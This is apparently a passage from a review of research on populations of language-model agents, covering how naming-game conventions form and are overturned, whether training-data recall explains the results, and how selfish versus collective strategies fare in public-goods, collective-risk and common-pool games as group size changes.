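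The result holds for most other models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the same game on twelve open-weight models, most of them much smaller, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five. Ten of the models formed conventions in at least 90% of runs. Qwen 1.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B never did, though the Llama model always succeeded when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. In these runs every agent saw the names in the same order, which makes agreement easier. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the order for each agent, seven of the eight models tested still reached a convention in every run, but more slowly.

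### Neutral agents, biased groups

To find out whether a population favours a word that its members don't, Ashery and colleagues measured two things. Individual bias is an agent's preference before it has met anyone, so they asked agents with empty memories to choose, thousands of times over. Collective bias is the tendency of whole populations to settle on one option, so they ran 40 populations of 24 agents and counted the winners. These are the results for the words Q and M:

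| Model | First choices of M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from one half. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

Llama 3 populations converged on M every time, even though the agents' first choices leaned, if anything, towards Q. A slight preference for M that the test missed therefore can't explain the result. Such a preference could have mattered, because in the minimal naming game with two words, even a small individual bias is enough to make a population of 24 converge on the favoured word.

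The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Its populations split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so they were not clearly biased by the 5% standard that the study applied to individual agents. The bias also depends on the choice of words. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which is well within the range of chance.

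When agents chose from ten letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents had no detectable initial preference, yet their populations settled on some letters more often than others. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents did have initial preferences. When the pool was the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents favoured A from the start and their populations always settled on it, so the group's choice reflected an individual bias.

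Letters may have associations for a model, so Ashery and colleagues also tried pairs of random six-character strings where Llama 3 was neutral between the two. The populations were still biased, including when the prompt was written as a narrative or a list of bullet points.

### Why M beats Q

With two words to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent whose word matched its partner's in its first meeting repeated that word 99.4% of the time. If the words didn't match, it switched 97.3% of the time.

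This habit alone can't produce agreement. When an agent saying Q meets one saying M, they exchange words, and when two agents match, neither changes. The number of agents saying Q would therefore stay the same for ever. A convention can form only if agents sometimes depart from the habit, and by its third choice Llama 3.1 was departing from it unevenly. The figures below, rearranged from the study's data, give the chance that an agent repeats its last word:

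| The agent's first two meetings | Last word was M | Last word was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, changed word, mismatch again | 55% | 15% |
| Match, then mismatch with the same word | 16% | 6% |
| Mismatch, changed word, match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Agents responded to success in almost the same way whichever word they had used. Their responses to failure depended more on the word, particularly after two mismatches in a row, when more than half kept M but few kept Q. This difference was enough to raise M's overall share to 56% at the third choice. The lead then grows because agents meet M more often, so they match on it more often and remember more successes with it.

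Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, doesn't seem to be responsible. An untuned version of Llama 3.1 was given two random strings it was neutral between, and on its second choice it chose one of them 63% of the time.

These figures qualify the claim that the group's preference can't be found in an individual. An agent that is neutral with an empty memory still favours one word with some memories. The percentages in the table come from showing memories to one model, so the preference was already in the model, and interaction with other agents produced the memories that brought it out. But someone who looked only at Llama 3.1's second choices, where Q was slightly ahead, would have predicted the wrong winner. A correct prediction requires knowing how the model responds to every memory and how often each memory arises, and those frequencies depend on the whole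 population.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) later made such predictions for populations far larger than 200. They found that interaction could even reverse the agents' first preference.

### Overturning a convention

Once a population has a convention, a few agents who always say something else may be able to change it. The smallest share of the population that can do this is called the critical mass.

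In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a minority must be to overturn a convention among people. They put 194 participants into ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group agree on a name for a face. Confederates then began entering the same alternative name every time. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31%, at least 72% of the other participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate determined whether the new name took over.

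These results fit a simple model in which each person says whichever name they have seen most often in their recent meetings. With a memory of 12 meetings, the population switches to a new name when the members committed to it reach about 24%. According to the *Supplementary Materials* (2018) to the experiment, this threshold is a little above 10% with a memory of four meetings and 40% with a memory of 100. If people like the new name twice as much as the established one, less than 10% is enough. Centola and colleagues therefore warn that 25% is not a universal value.

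Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. They filled every agent's memory with one word, then added agents who always said the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent meetings were matches, a stricter standard than in the human study, where half of the other participants had to adopt the new name.

| Model | Population | Fixed agents needed to overturn M | Fixed agents needed to overturn Q |
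|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The strong convention was harder to overturn in every population except Claude's, which also had the least collective bias. This agrees with the human model, in which a challenger that people prefer needs fewer supporters. In the extreme case, Llama 3.1 agents abandoned universal Q without any fixed agents to push them.

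Memory length alone can't account for the range of thresholds. In the human model, a memory of five meetings puts the threshold between 10% and 24%, far below the figures for Llama 2. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings, which may partly explain their low thresholds.

Other tests also found thresholds above and below the human figure. Of the nine models Bin Tareaf tested with committed minorities, two tipped at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while two did not tip even at 40%. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents with stored policies, which are tables of how likely a model is to choose each word given each possible memory. They used eleven pairs of words, such as she/he and old/young. When any agent could meet any other, the median committed minority needed to overturn a strong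 convention was 17% for GPT-4o, 24% for Llama 3.1, 29% for Phi-4 and 44% for QwQ-32B. For weak conventions, the median ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.1) to 26% (Phi-4).

The position of committed agents in a network can matter more than their number. Passaro and colleagues also placed the agents on a network where a few had many contacts and most had few. The median critical mass was 16% when the committed agents were scattered at random, 35% when they were the agents with the fewest contacts, and 3% when they were those with the most.

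### Choosing between equilibria

These results are consistent with the view that populations approach equilibrium, since universal Q and universal M are both Nash equilibria of the naming game and the populations ended at one or the other. Ashery and colleagues' findings concern equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium a population reaches. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of 16 networked agents playing the same game, also describes its subject as equilibrium selection. Flint and colleagues likewise treat the two words as competing equilibria, each with its own basin of attraction, the set of starting conditions that lead a population to it.

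*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that researchers already knew that payoffs for matching produce conventions, so it is unsurprising that the agents reached one. It is more informative that they settled on M rather than Q so consistently, since game theory gives no reason to prefer either word.

A population can finish in equilibrium even though its members do not reliably play best responses along the way. In a population where everyone says Q, an agent loses points by switching to M, but Llama 3.1 agents switched anyway and the rest of the population followed. Llama 2 agents made the opposite error and kept the old word when switching would have earned them more. With 15 of the 24 agents fixed on the new word, an ordinary agent would meet one of them about two times in three. Adopting the new word would then earn at least 48 points a meeting on average, and keeping the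 old one at most 2, yet these populations did not complete the switch within the 30 population rounds allowed.

M's consistent wins also raise the question of whether universal M is a convention, since a convention has to be something that could have been otherwise. For Llama 3 it could have been, because although M won all 40 runs, populations that started with everyone saying Q kept saying Q. For Llama 3.1, universal Q does not last even when the experimenters impose it, so only one stable pattern was possible with these two words.

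## The case that training data and prompts fix the outcome

The models used in these experiments were trained on a great deal of game theory, probably including papers on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that this could explain what Ashery and colleagues saw. A model that recognises a coordination game can reproduce the agreement that its training data describes as the usual result. An observer could not distinguish a population that does this from one that forms a convention for itself.

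### Asking the models what they recognise

Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognised the game by showing them the rules from the original prompt, without any record of play. They asked each model whether the setup resembled any known model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would converge globally. Each model answered ten times. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg checked the labels by hand.

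Most of the models identified the setup as a coordination game and recommended repeating a word that had worked. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would settle on a single choice. GPT-4.1 compared the setup to the Battle of the Sexes and predicted that the players would "lock in" to the first word they matched on. It did not use the term "naming game".

Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule they found in the simulation code, which makes agents drop their other words after a match, as in the minimal naming game. They argue that a word that has matched once is then more likely to match again, so the population's convergence is trivial.

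Disguising the game would not satisfy proponents of this view, because a model can recognise the game's structure even if the words are replaced with strange symbols. In the El Farol problem, for example, people want to go to a bar only when it isn't crowded. *In Search of Machine Normativity* reports that GPT-4o agents behaved the same way when the prompt said "Bar" instead of "El Farol Bar", but notes that they may have recognised the problem anyway.

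Barrie and Törnberg would accept a test that used a completely new game or strictly controlled the model's training data. They also see promise in examining a model's internal features as it processes the prompt, and in measuring how well it predicts the text, since familiar text is easier to predict. A new game is hard to design because it must be absent from the training data and still capture something researchers want to know about human behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that studies of people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes.

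### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. The rule treats all words alike and acts on one pair at a time, so it can't explain why populations favour M over Q. This is a good answer on bias. The objection still partly applies to the simpler finding that populations agree at all, because the minimal naming game shows that such a rule can be enough for agreement.

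Leakage seems unlikely to explain the consensus. GPT-4.1 had described a game between two players, and when eight models were asked five times each whether they were playing a single opponent or a whole population, every answer was a single opponent. Agents that didn't know there was a population could hardly have been steering it towards a consensus they remembered.

GPT-4.1's recommended strategy would not have produced a consensus either. Suppose half the agents first match on Q and the other half on M. If they all keep that word for good, the population stays divided. For everyone to agree, some agents have to give up a word that has worked for them.

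These two points refute the claim that agents knowingly act out the population's known result. They don't rule out the weaker claim that models learned from their training text to repeat what works and change what doesn't, and that these habits lead to consensus without any agent aiming at it. But the agents in the minimal naming game also follow rules that someone else gave them, and researchers still call their consensus emergent. The origin of the habits matters more when the agents are meant to represent people.

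The reply also lists results that it says recall can't explain:

- **Committed minorities.** Agents that were replaying a script would keep the established word, but a large enough minority made them change it. This rules out a script with a fixed ending. It doesn't rule out a learned habit of following one's partners.
- **Spontaneous switching.** Llama 3.1 agents abandoned universal Q with nobody pushing them. An agent that had learned to stick with an established convention would have stayed, so this is the hardest result for Barrie and Törnberg to explain.
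- **Collective bias.** The literature on coordination games gives no reason to choose M over Q, and the favoured word differs between models. The bias may well come from training data, but not from having read about the experiment.

Ashery and colleagues say they chose a coordination game partly because an agent can't work out which word to use just from knowing the game. They concede that leakage may be a serious problem elsewhere. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' answers gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game.

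Proponents of this view also argue that a model can recognise a game and still take its instructions literally. Both sides questioned models that were not playing at the time, so the answers do not settle this.

### Recognition is becoming more common

Newer models often recognise experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) reviews 576 simulation studies and tests whether six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, can work out each study's purpose from its instructions. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers, the success rate was 50.8%. The samples differ, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

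The models recognised the purpose of coordination games about 63% of the time, compared with 84% for strategic games in general and 95% for bargaining games. The lower rate fits Ashery and colleagues' reason for choosing a coordination game, though the review covers only eight studies of such games.

A group of agents can behave differently when its members recognise a theory in the prompt. In an experiment on friendships and enmities among three agents, the original prompt listed all the relationships. The agents often cited Heider's balance theory, which holds that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, and 60.7% of the resulting groups were balanced as the theory predicts. The figure fell to 34.4% when the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation and could no longer recognise the theory from the prompt. Hiding the theory and giving the agents more varied profiles accounted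 for the drop, while letting them interact made almost no difference by itself.

### When the remembered result no longer pays

Changing a game's payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong can distinguish a model that reasons from one that recites. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) proposed similar tests and predicted that models would retrieve the textbook solution in famous games and follow other patterns in new ones.

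Bin Tareaf built the most comprehensive test so far, a benchmark called SILICA. It covers 9,115 runs of twelve open-weight models in five kinds of game: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, bargaining games, the naming game and the 11–20 game. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points. Each receives the number they ask for, plus 20 more if it is exactly one less than the other player's number.

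Each game came in four versions. One was the standard game, another had a new cover story and new labels, and a third also had different numbers. The fourth changed the incentives:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating became the best response whatever the other player did.
- The naming game rewarded mismatches.
- The 11–20 game paid the bonus for asking for more than the other player instead of less.
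- In the ultimatum game, where one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it, rejecting now earned 40 points instead of nothing.

The ultimatum game gave the clearest results, because Bin Tareaf showed every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. A responder should accept any offer in the standard game and reject any offer below 40 in the altered one. Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, got the altered game right. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above.

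Qwen3 32B looked more like it was relying on memory. It rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly the threshold people use in the standard game. Other models followed neither the payoffs nor the literature. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 rejected almost every offer in the standard game, where rejecting never earns more than accepting.

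Models also showed traces of recall in the prisoner's dilemma. People often defect in the last round, when nobody can punish them. When cooperation was always the better move, Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds. Three of the ten models tested showed some last-round defection of this kind.

The altered naming game is harder to interpret. Bin Tareaf reports that rewarding mismatches did not reverse convention formation, and takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. This seems to mean that populations kept agreeing on one name even when agreeing lost them points. If so, the agents were not responding to their payoffs, which would support the critics.

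SILICA also asked each model, outside the game, whether it recognised the experiment, but the answers did not predict how the model behaved. This weakens the inference Barrie and Törnberg draw from their questions, at least for small models.

In the public goods game, most models reproduced neither the human result nor the textbook one. Eight of eleven models started close to the human level, but seven increased their contributions over time and only one reduced them, as people do. People contribute more when they can punish low contributors, but this option significantly lowered final contributions in four of nine models, and the models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls. If the training data included the human experiments, most models matched only the starting contributions.

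Two-player games also provide evidence against pure memorisation. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in very different styles, although they had presumably read the same literature on it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised the rules of tic-tac-toe and Nim and found that models could often adapt, though they still made mistakes. Neither study would satisfy Barrie and Törnberg, who expect a model to recognise a familiar game even when it is disguised.

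### What happened when the names were shuffled

SILICA's most important result came from a correction to its design. In the standard naming game, 24 agents chose from ten names, and a convention counted as formed once at least 95% of the last 50 interactions were matches. Six models met this threshold after 50 interactions, the earliest the rule allowed. Bin Tareaf had kept records of early play for five of them, and in all five, each of the first twenty interactions was a match on the first name in the list. Agents choosing at random would have matched one time in ten.

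The models seemed able to coordinate from the start, without adjusting their choices to one another's. Every agent saw the same names in the same order, so they might have shared a preference for a particular name or just for whichever came first. The program also replaced any unreadable answer with the first name.

Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. Seven of the eight models tested still formed a convention in every run. The study summarises them as taking 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, but also reports that R1-Distill took no longer than before. The five models that had agreed at once now needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma 2 went from 130 to 250. All six still settled on the same name as before, so the name itself affected their choice, not only its position. The eighth model, Qwen2.5 7B, formed a convention in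 two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long.

A run that meets the 95% rule at interaction 75 must have produced almost only matches after interaction 25, when each agent had played about twice. In the run that took 129 interactions, agents had played six or seven times before they began to match consistently. The negotiation was short, but the agents did have to adjust. The minimal naming game took a median of 2,076 interactions, and every model that converged did so two to 28 times faster.

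A shared prior explains how quickly the agents converge. A prior is a preference that an agent brings to the game, and copies of one model bring the same one. As an invented example, suppose every agent picks the same favourite name half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Two agents will then match about 28% of the time, nearly three times as often as agents without a preference. This gives the favourite a large head start, but the agents still have to adjust to one another to match 95% of the time. The prior alone would produce that rate only if each agent picked the favourite about 97% of the time.

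The correction doesn't undermine the original experiment, because Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list from the beginning and left the popular letter A out of their main pool. A shared prior may still have helped Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which had first preferences among the ten letters. It is a poor explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, because the tests detected no first preferences in either model.

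### Wording and layout

Critics argue that the experimenter's prompt, as well as the training data, can decide the result, sometimes through an explicit instruction. In one simulation of how fake news spreads, the prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias. *The PIMMUR Principles* found that deleting this instruction cut the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%.

Less visible choices, such as the layout of a prompt, can matter as much. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, distinguish changes to a simulation's design, such as a different network, from changes that only present the same information differently. They told two agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff. With GPT-5.2, writing these instructions as a bulleted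 list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. How the prompt displayed past rounds usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

SILICA found the same unevenness. Changes to what agents were told, including their personality or how much they remembered, significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes to presentation did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those effects were very large. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B, from about 85% to 27%, and by 40 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Phi-3 agents formed conventions in 90% of runs when their personality was described in a sentence, but stopped forming them when it was set out as a table.

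When Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3 8B to reason step by step, its cooperation fell by 99 points. This was one of the largest effects, even though many researchers would consider the instruction neutral.

Results that change with the order in which a prompt lists the actions support the claim that prompts can fix outcomes, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that models reproduce their training data. The literature on the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on which action is listed first, so a model reproducing a known result from it should do so in either order.

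### Committed minorities and the limits of SILICA

SILICA also tested how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. The table gives the smallest share that succeeded in at least half of the runs:

| Model | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 14B | 20% |
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B | 30% |
| Qwen3 14B, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3 mini | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B | more than 40% |

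None of these thresholds matches the human range, which Bin Tareaf puts at 21 to 25%. This mismatch is not good evidence against recall, because agents see only their own last five interactions, and even an agent that remembered the human figure could not tell whether the committed minority had reached it. The thresholds are better evidence that agents respond to what their partners do, and that different models respond differently. In one run with Qwen3 32B, six committed agents out of 24 won over everyone else within 162 interactions of starting.

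SILICA reveals little about scale. Bin Tareaf tried groups of 8 and 50 but includes them in the totals for design changes and draws no separate conclusion about group size. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the only one trained to reason completed only part of the tests. The control with shuffled names seems to rest on about three runs per model. Frontier models recognise experiments more readily, so they may rely on recall more than these models did. Alternatively, they may follow the payoffs more closely, as R1-Distill did.

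### Recall, shared preferences and adjustment

The claim that training data produced the outcome can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. It can mean that a model reproduces the results of an experiment in its training data, that copies of the model share a preference, or that the model has learned a way of responding to other agents.

A model that is recalling a published experiment should keep reproducing its result even when doing so no longer improves the model's score. Qwen3 32B's last-round defections are an example. In the naming game, an agent can use recall to predict that players will usually agree, but not which of two interchangeable words they will agree on.

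Agents with a shared preference should match before they have any experience of one another. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions with several equally good answers, where the aim was to give the same answer as someone else. The models never interacted, yet they often matched as well as people did, and models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. They did worse than people when the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help, and GPT-oss-120B sometimes produced a long argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. People also rely on shared ideas of what stands out, so a convention that starts this way is still a real convention, but it needs much less interaction than one that starts without a shared preference.

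An agent adjusts if its choices depend on what its partners do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes testing for adjustment by removing the agents' ability to affect one another's rewards and seeing whether the shared behaviour disappears. In the naming game, this could mean giving agents points at random. If they still agreed as quickly as before, a shared preference would be enough to explain their agreement.

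Models can adjust to others even without a live partner. *In Search of Machine Normativity* discusses an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which the prompt contained wrong answers from invented participants, and models often abandoned a correct answer to agree with them. The models had learned to conform from text written by people. Llama 3.1 may have acquired its naming-game habits the same way, including its tendency to keep M more often than Q after two failures.

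## The case that self-interest and imitation lead large groups to poor outcomes

Copying can spread defection in a social dilemma, because the agents with the highest payoffs are often those that take advantage of others. In the naming game, by contrast, an agent that copies its partners helps everyone, because all agents benefit from choosing the same name. People may also contribute to the spread of defection. If they choose an AI assistant, tell it how selfish to be, and then switch to whatever gave their neighbours higher payoffs, cooperative assistants could lose their users.

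*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates this process with 512 users. Up to 64 agents play one game together, whereas earlier evolutionary studies of language models mostly used two-player games such as the donor game. Except where noted, the results below come from the later version of the paper, which uses the small, cheap models Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

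### Three games

Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, each agent either cooperates or defects, then learns how many of the others cooperated, but not which ones.

- In the public goods game, each agent has one unit per round to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all n members. With c contributors, an agent earns 2c/n, plus 1 if it kept its unit. Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
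- In the collective-risk game, a disaster happens unless at least half the group contributes. Averting it is worth 2 to every member, and an agent that doesn't contribute has 1 extra either way.
- In the common-pool game, the group harvests a stock that starts at its maximum, 4n. When the stock is S, a restrained agent takes S/2n and a greedy one takes twice that. The remainder, R, then grows by 2R(1 − R/4n), up to the maximum. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains and grows back completely, so each agent takes 2 a round, or 40 in all. If everyone is greedy, each takes 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

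### Plans turned into code

Willis and colleagues asked a language model to describe a strategy in words, then to write it as a program that reads the record of play and returns a move. The program plays without further calls to the model, since calling it for every move of every agent would be slow and expensive. A developer can also inspect a strategy before anyone uses it, but an agent can't revise its strategy during a game.

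The prompt contained the payoff rules, a statement that players could not communicate, and a request for a strategy with a particular attitude. The attitude was described by one of the words "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial" in the Collective instruction, and "selfish", "self-interested", "individualistic" or "opportunistic" in the Selfish instruction. Each model interpreted these words for itself and wrote 512 strategies for each instruction in each game.

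The programs mostly choose their moves based on what other players did in earlier rounds. In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical Collective program contributes in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Its most typical Selfish program defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it contributes if at least half of its opponents contributed in each of the previous two rounds, and defects permanently if fewer than half contributed in each of those rounds.

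A Selfish agent cooperates only if enough others contribute first. Suppose a group of 64 contains only Selfish and Collective agents. If 24 are Collective, those 24 contribute in round 1 but then stop because they are fewer than half the group, and nobody contributes again. If 40 are Collective, they keep contributing, the 24 Selfish agents join them in round 3, and all 64 contribute until the Selfish agents defect in round 20.

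### Groups of 4 to 256

Willis and colleagues tested how one model's strategies interact by mixing Collective and Selfish agents in different proportions in groups of 4 to 256. They measured welfare efficiency, which is the group's total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the worst it could obtain and 1 is the best.

In the public goods game, welfare collapsed in Claude and GPT groups when the share of Collective agents fell to around 40%. GPT groups with a Selfish majority came close to the worst possible result. Gemini groups did well even when every agent was Selfish, largely because Gemini's Selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate in the first round.

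Groups in the collective-risk game did best when about half the agents were Collective, because contributions beyond half are wasted. Claude needed about 40% Collective agents to reach high welfare, GPT about 45% and Gemini about 50%. Below those levels, welfare fell faster in larger groups.

Gemini managed the common pool well in groups of four, whatever the mix of Collective and Selfish instructions. In groups of 64, it reached only 50% efficiency even when every agent was Collective. Claude and GPT did well at every group size when all their agents were Collective, but their Selfish-majority groups did worse as group size increased.

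In the first version of the paper, which used some older models, GPT-5 Mini did extremely badly in the collective-risk game in groups of 16 or more. Some of its programs assumed that players would take turns, with even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the prompt had ruled out any such arrangement. When the others didn't follow this pattern, these programs defected to punish them.

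In the abstract of that version, Willis and colleagues also wrote that "more recent models tend to produce worse societal outcomes" when agents put their own gain first. The later version drops this claim and includes no older models that could test it. The original evidence was hard to interpret because one of the older models, Mistral 7B, wrote almost the same programs under both instructions. Its groups may have done comparatively well under the selfish instruction because the model failed to follow it.

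### Copying better-paid users

The main simulation lets users change their minds. Each of the 512 users has one of the three models and one of the two instructions, which makes six combinations, and plays a strategy drawn at random from the matching set. A generation then goes as follows:

1. Every user plays four games in random groups, all of 4 or all of 64.
2. Each user looks at one other user, picked at random, and copies that user's model and instruction with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sg)). Here g is the other user's payoff minus their own, after rescaling, and s is the strength of selection, normally 1. A user copies someone who earned the same half the time, someone 1 better off 73% of the time, and someone 1 worse off 27% of the time.
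3. Each user's model and instruction each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random, which comes to two or three changes per generation across the population.
4. Anyone whose model or instruction changed draws a new strategy.

Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. The population never settled completely, so they averaged the last 100 generations:

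| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The groups scored 23% in the collective-risk game, slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. The worst result in that game is to fall one contributor short, because the contributions are then wasted.

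In groups of 64, GPT's Selfish strategies spread to 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four made almost no difference. Selection strength mattered more. At a quarter of the normal strength, efficiency in groups of 64 was 19%, 26% and 24% in the three games, compared with 1%, 24% and 8% at four times the normal strength. Groups of four did much better than groups of 64 at every strength tested.

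### What group size does to the incentive

In the public goods game, each contributed unit adds 2 to the group's total regardless of group size, but in a group of n agents the contributor gets back only 2/n. That return is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64, so an agent loses 0.5 per unit contributed in the small group and about 0.97 in the large one.

Comparing groups of 4 with groups of 64 therefore changes both the number of players and the private return on cooperating. The number of users stays at 512 throughout, although the first version's abstract attributes the risk to growing "population sizes". Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would keep the return at 0.5 and so separate the effect of group size from that of the return. The first version reports very similar results with a multiplier of 3 in single-model groups, but this raises the return in a group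 of 64 to only 0.05.

In the other games, too, one agent's choice has less effect in a larger group. In the collective-risk game, a contribution matters only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short of the threshold. If every other agent tosses a coin to decide whether to contribute, the chance of this is 37.5% in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64. An agent that contributes therefore gives up 1 and gets back an average of 0.75 in the smaller group or 0.20 in the larger one. In the common-pool game, one greedy agent among restrained ones lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64.

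These incentives alone don't show that large groups must fail. All members of a group see a defection at once, so punishment doesn't have to spread from player to player as it does among strangers. If the public goods game had no known end and everyone permanently stopped contributing after one defection, the minimum discount factor for cooperation to be an equilibrium would be 1/3 in groups of four and just under 1/2 in groups of 64. With a known last round, fully rational players would defect throughout at either size. Equilibrium theory therefore doesn't explain why one size did so much better than the other, so the explanation has to come from the programs the models wrote and from who copied whom.

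The effect of copying is clearest in the collective-risk game, where it can destroy a good equilibrium. When exactly half the group contributes, contributors earn 2 and free riders earn 3. This is the best possible outcome for the group, and nobody can gain by switching alone, because a contributor who stopped would cause the disaster and earn 1. But a user who sees only that free riders earn more will want to copy them, and the first contributor to do so causes the disaster.

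### How small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to selection between groups. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of Collective agents. If these groups earn much more than the rest, the average Collective user can do better than the average Selfish user, even though Selfish users do better in mixed groups.

An invented example shows how strongly this depends on size. In the public goods game, let Collective agents contribute in round 1 and continue only while everyone else does. Let Selfish agents never contribute. In a mixed group of four, a Collective agent loses 0.5 by contributing in round 1, and then everyone defects. In an all-Collective group, each agent earns 1 extra in each of the remaining 19 rounds. If a share x of the population is Collective, an agent's three partners are all Collective with probability x³,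 so Collective users are ahead on average when

19x³ > 0.5, or x > 30%.

In groups of 64, the condition is 19x⁶³ > 0.97, or x > 95%. When the population is evenly split, a Collective agent's chance of having only Collective partners is one in eight in groups of four and about one in nine quintillion in groups of 64.

Cooperation survives in the example because the agents respond to one another. If Collective agents contributed unconditionally, their users would always earn 0.5 less than Selfish users, even in groups of four, because random grouping gives both kinds of user the same partners on average.

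Biologists describe the balance with the Price equation, which *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* applies to public goods games. The equation splits the change in a trait's frequency into the effect of differences between groups and the effect of differences within them. Groups with more cooperators earn more, but within each group free riders earn more than cooperators. In the paper's model, successful groups also grow. In the simulation of Willis and colleagues, groups break up after every game, and a successful strategy carries over only when other users copy it.

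Selection between groups explains less of the 91% welfare efficiency in the common-pool game than it seems to. By the end, 84% of users in groups of four had Gemini, and almost half of these gave it the Selfish instruction. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the Collective share fell to 12% and 87% of users had Gemini with the Selfish instruction, yet welfare efficiency rose to 94%. Cooperation survived because users chose Gemini, whose programs manage the stock well in groups of four even under the Selfish instruction.

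The share of Collective users also predicts welfare poorly in the collective-risk game, where groups of four reached 57% efficiency with only 18% Collective users. *Beneficial laggards*, a theoretical study of threshold games, finds that selection within and between groups can produce a stable mixture of cooperators and free riders. Free riders can help the group by keeping it from investing more than it needs.

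Dividing a population into smaller groups doesn't always favour cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* simulated a population of 120 simple agents and varied the number of groups. Dividing the population helped cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was 1.5, hurt it when the benefit was 3, and made no difference when it was 6.

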